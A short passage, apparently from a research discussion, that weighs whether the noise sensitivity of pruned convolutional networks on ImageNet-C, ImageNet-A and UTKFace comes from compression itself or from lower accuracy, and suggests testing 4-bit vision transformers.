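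Noise sensitivity is probably also specific to compression, because compressed networks lose much more accuracy on noisy images than on clean ones. It seems to depend on the pruning method rather than on sparsity alone, since some networks with a tenth of their weights withstood corruption better than dense ones. Neither the ImageNet-C results nor the class-by-class results include a comparison with a dense network of equal accuracy.

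The losses on new photographs and under most other corruptions are close to the ordinary loss of accuracy, so a less accurate dense network would probably show them too. Without a comparison to such a network, the results on ImageNet-A and UTKFace could be due to either compression itself or lower accuracy.

These experiments used pruned convolutional networks, a few of them with binary weights, so they can't show how noise would affect a 4-bit vision transformer. That is worth testing because noise could push activations outside the range set by clean calibration images.
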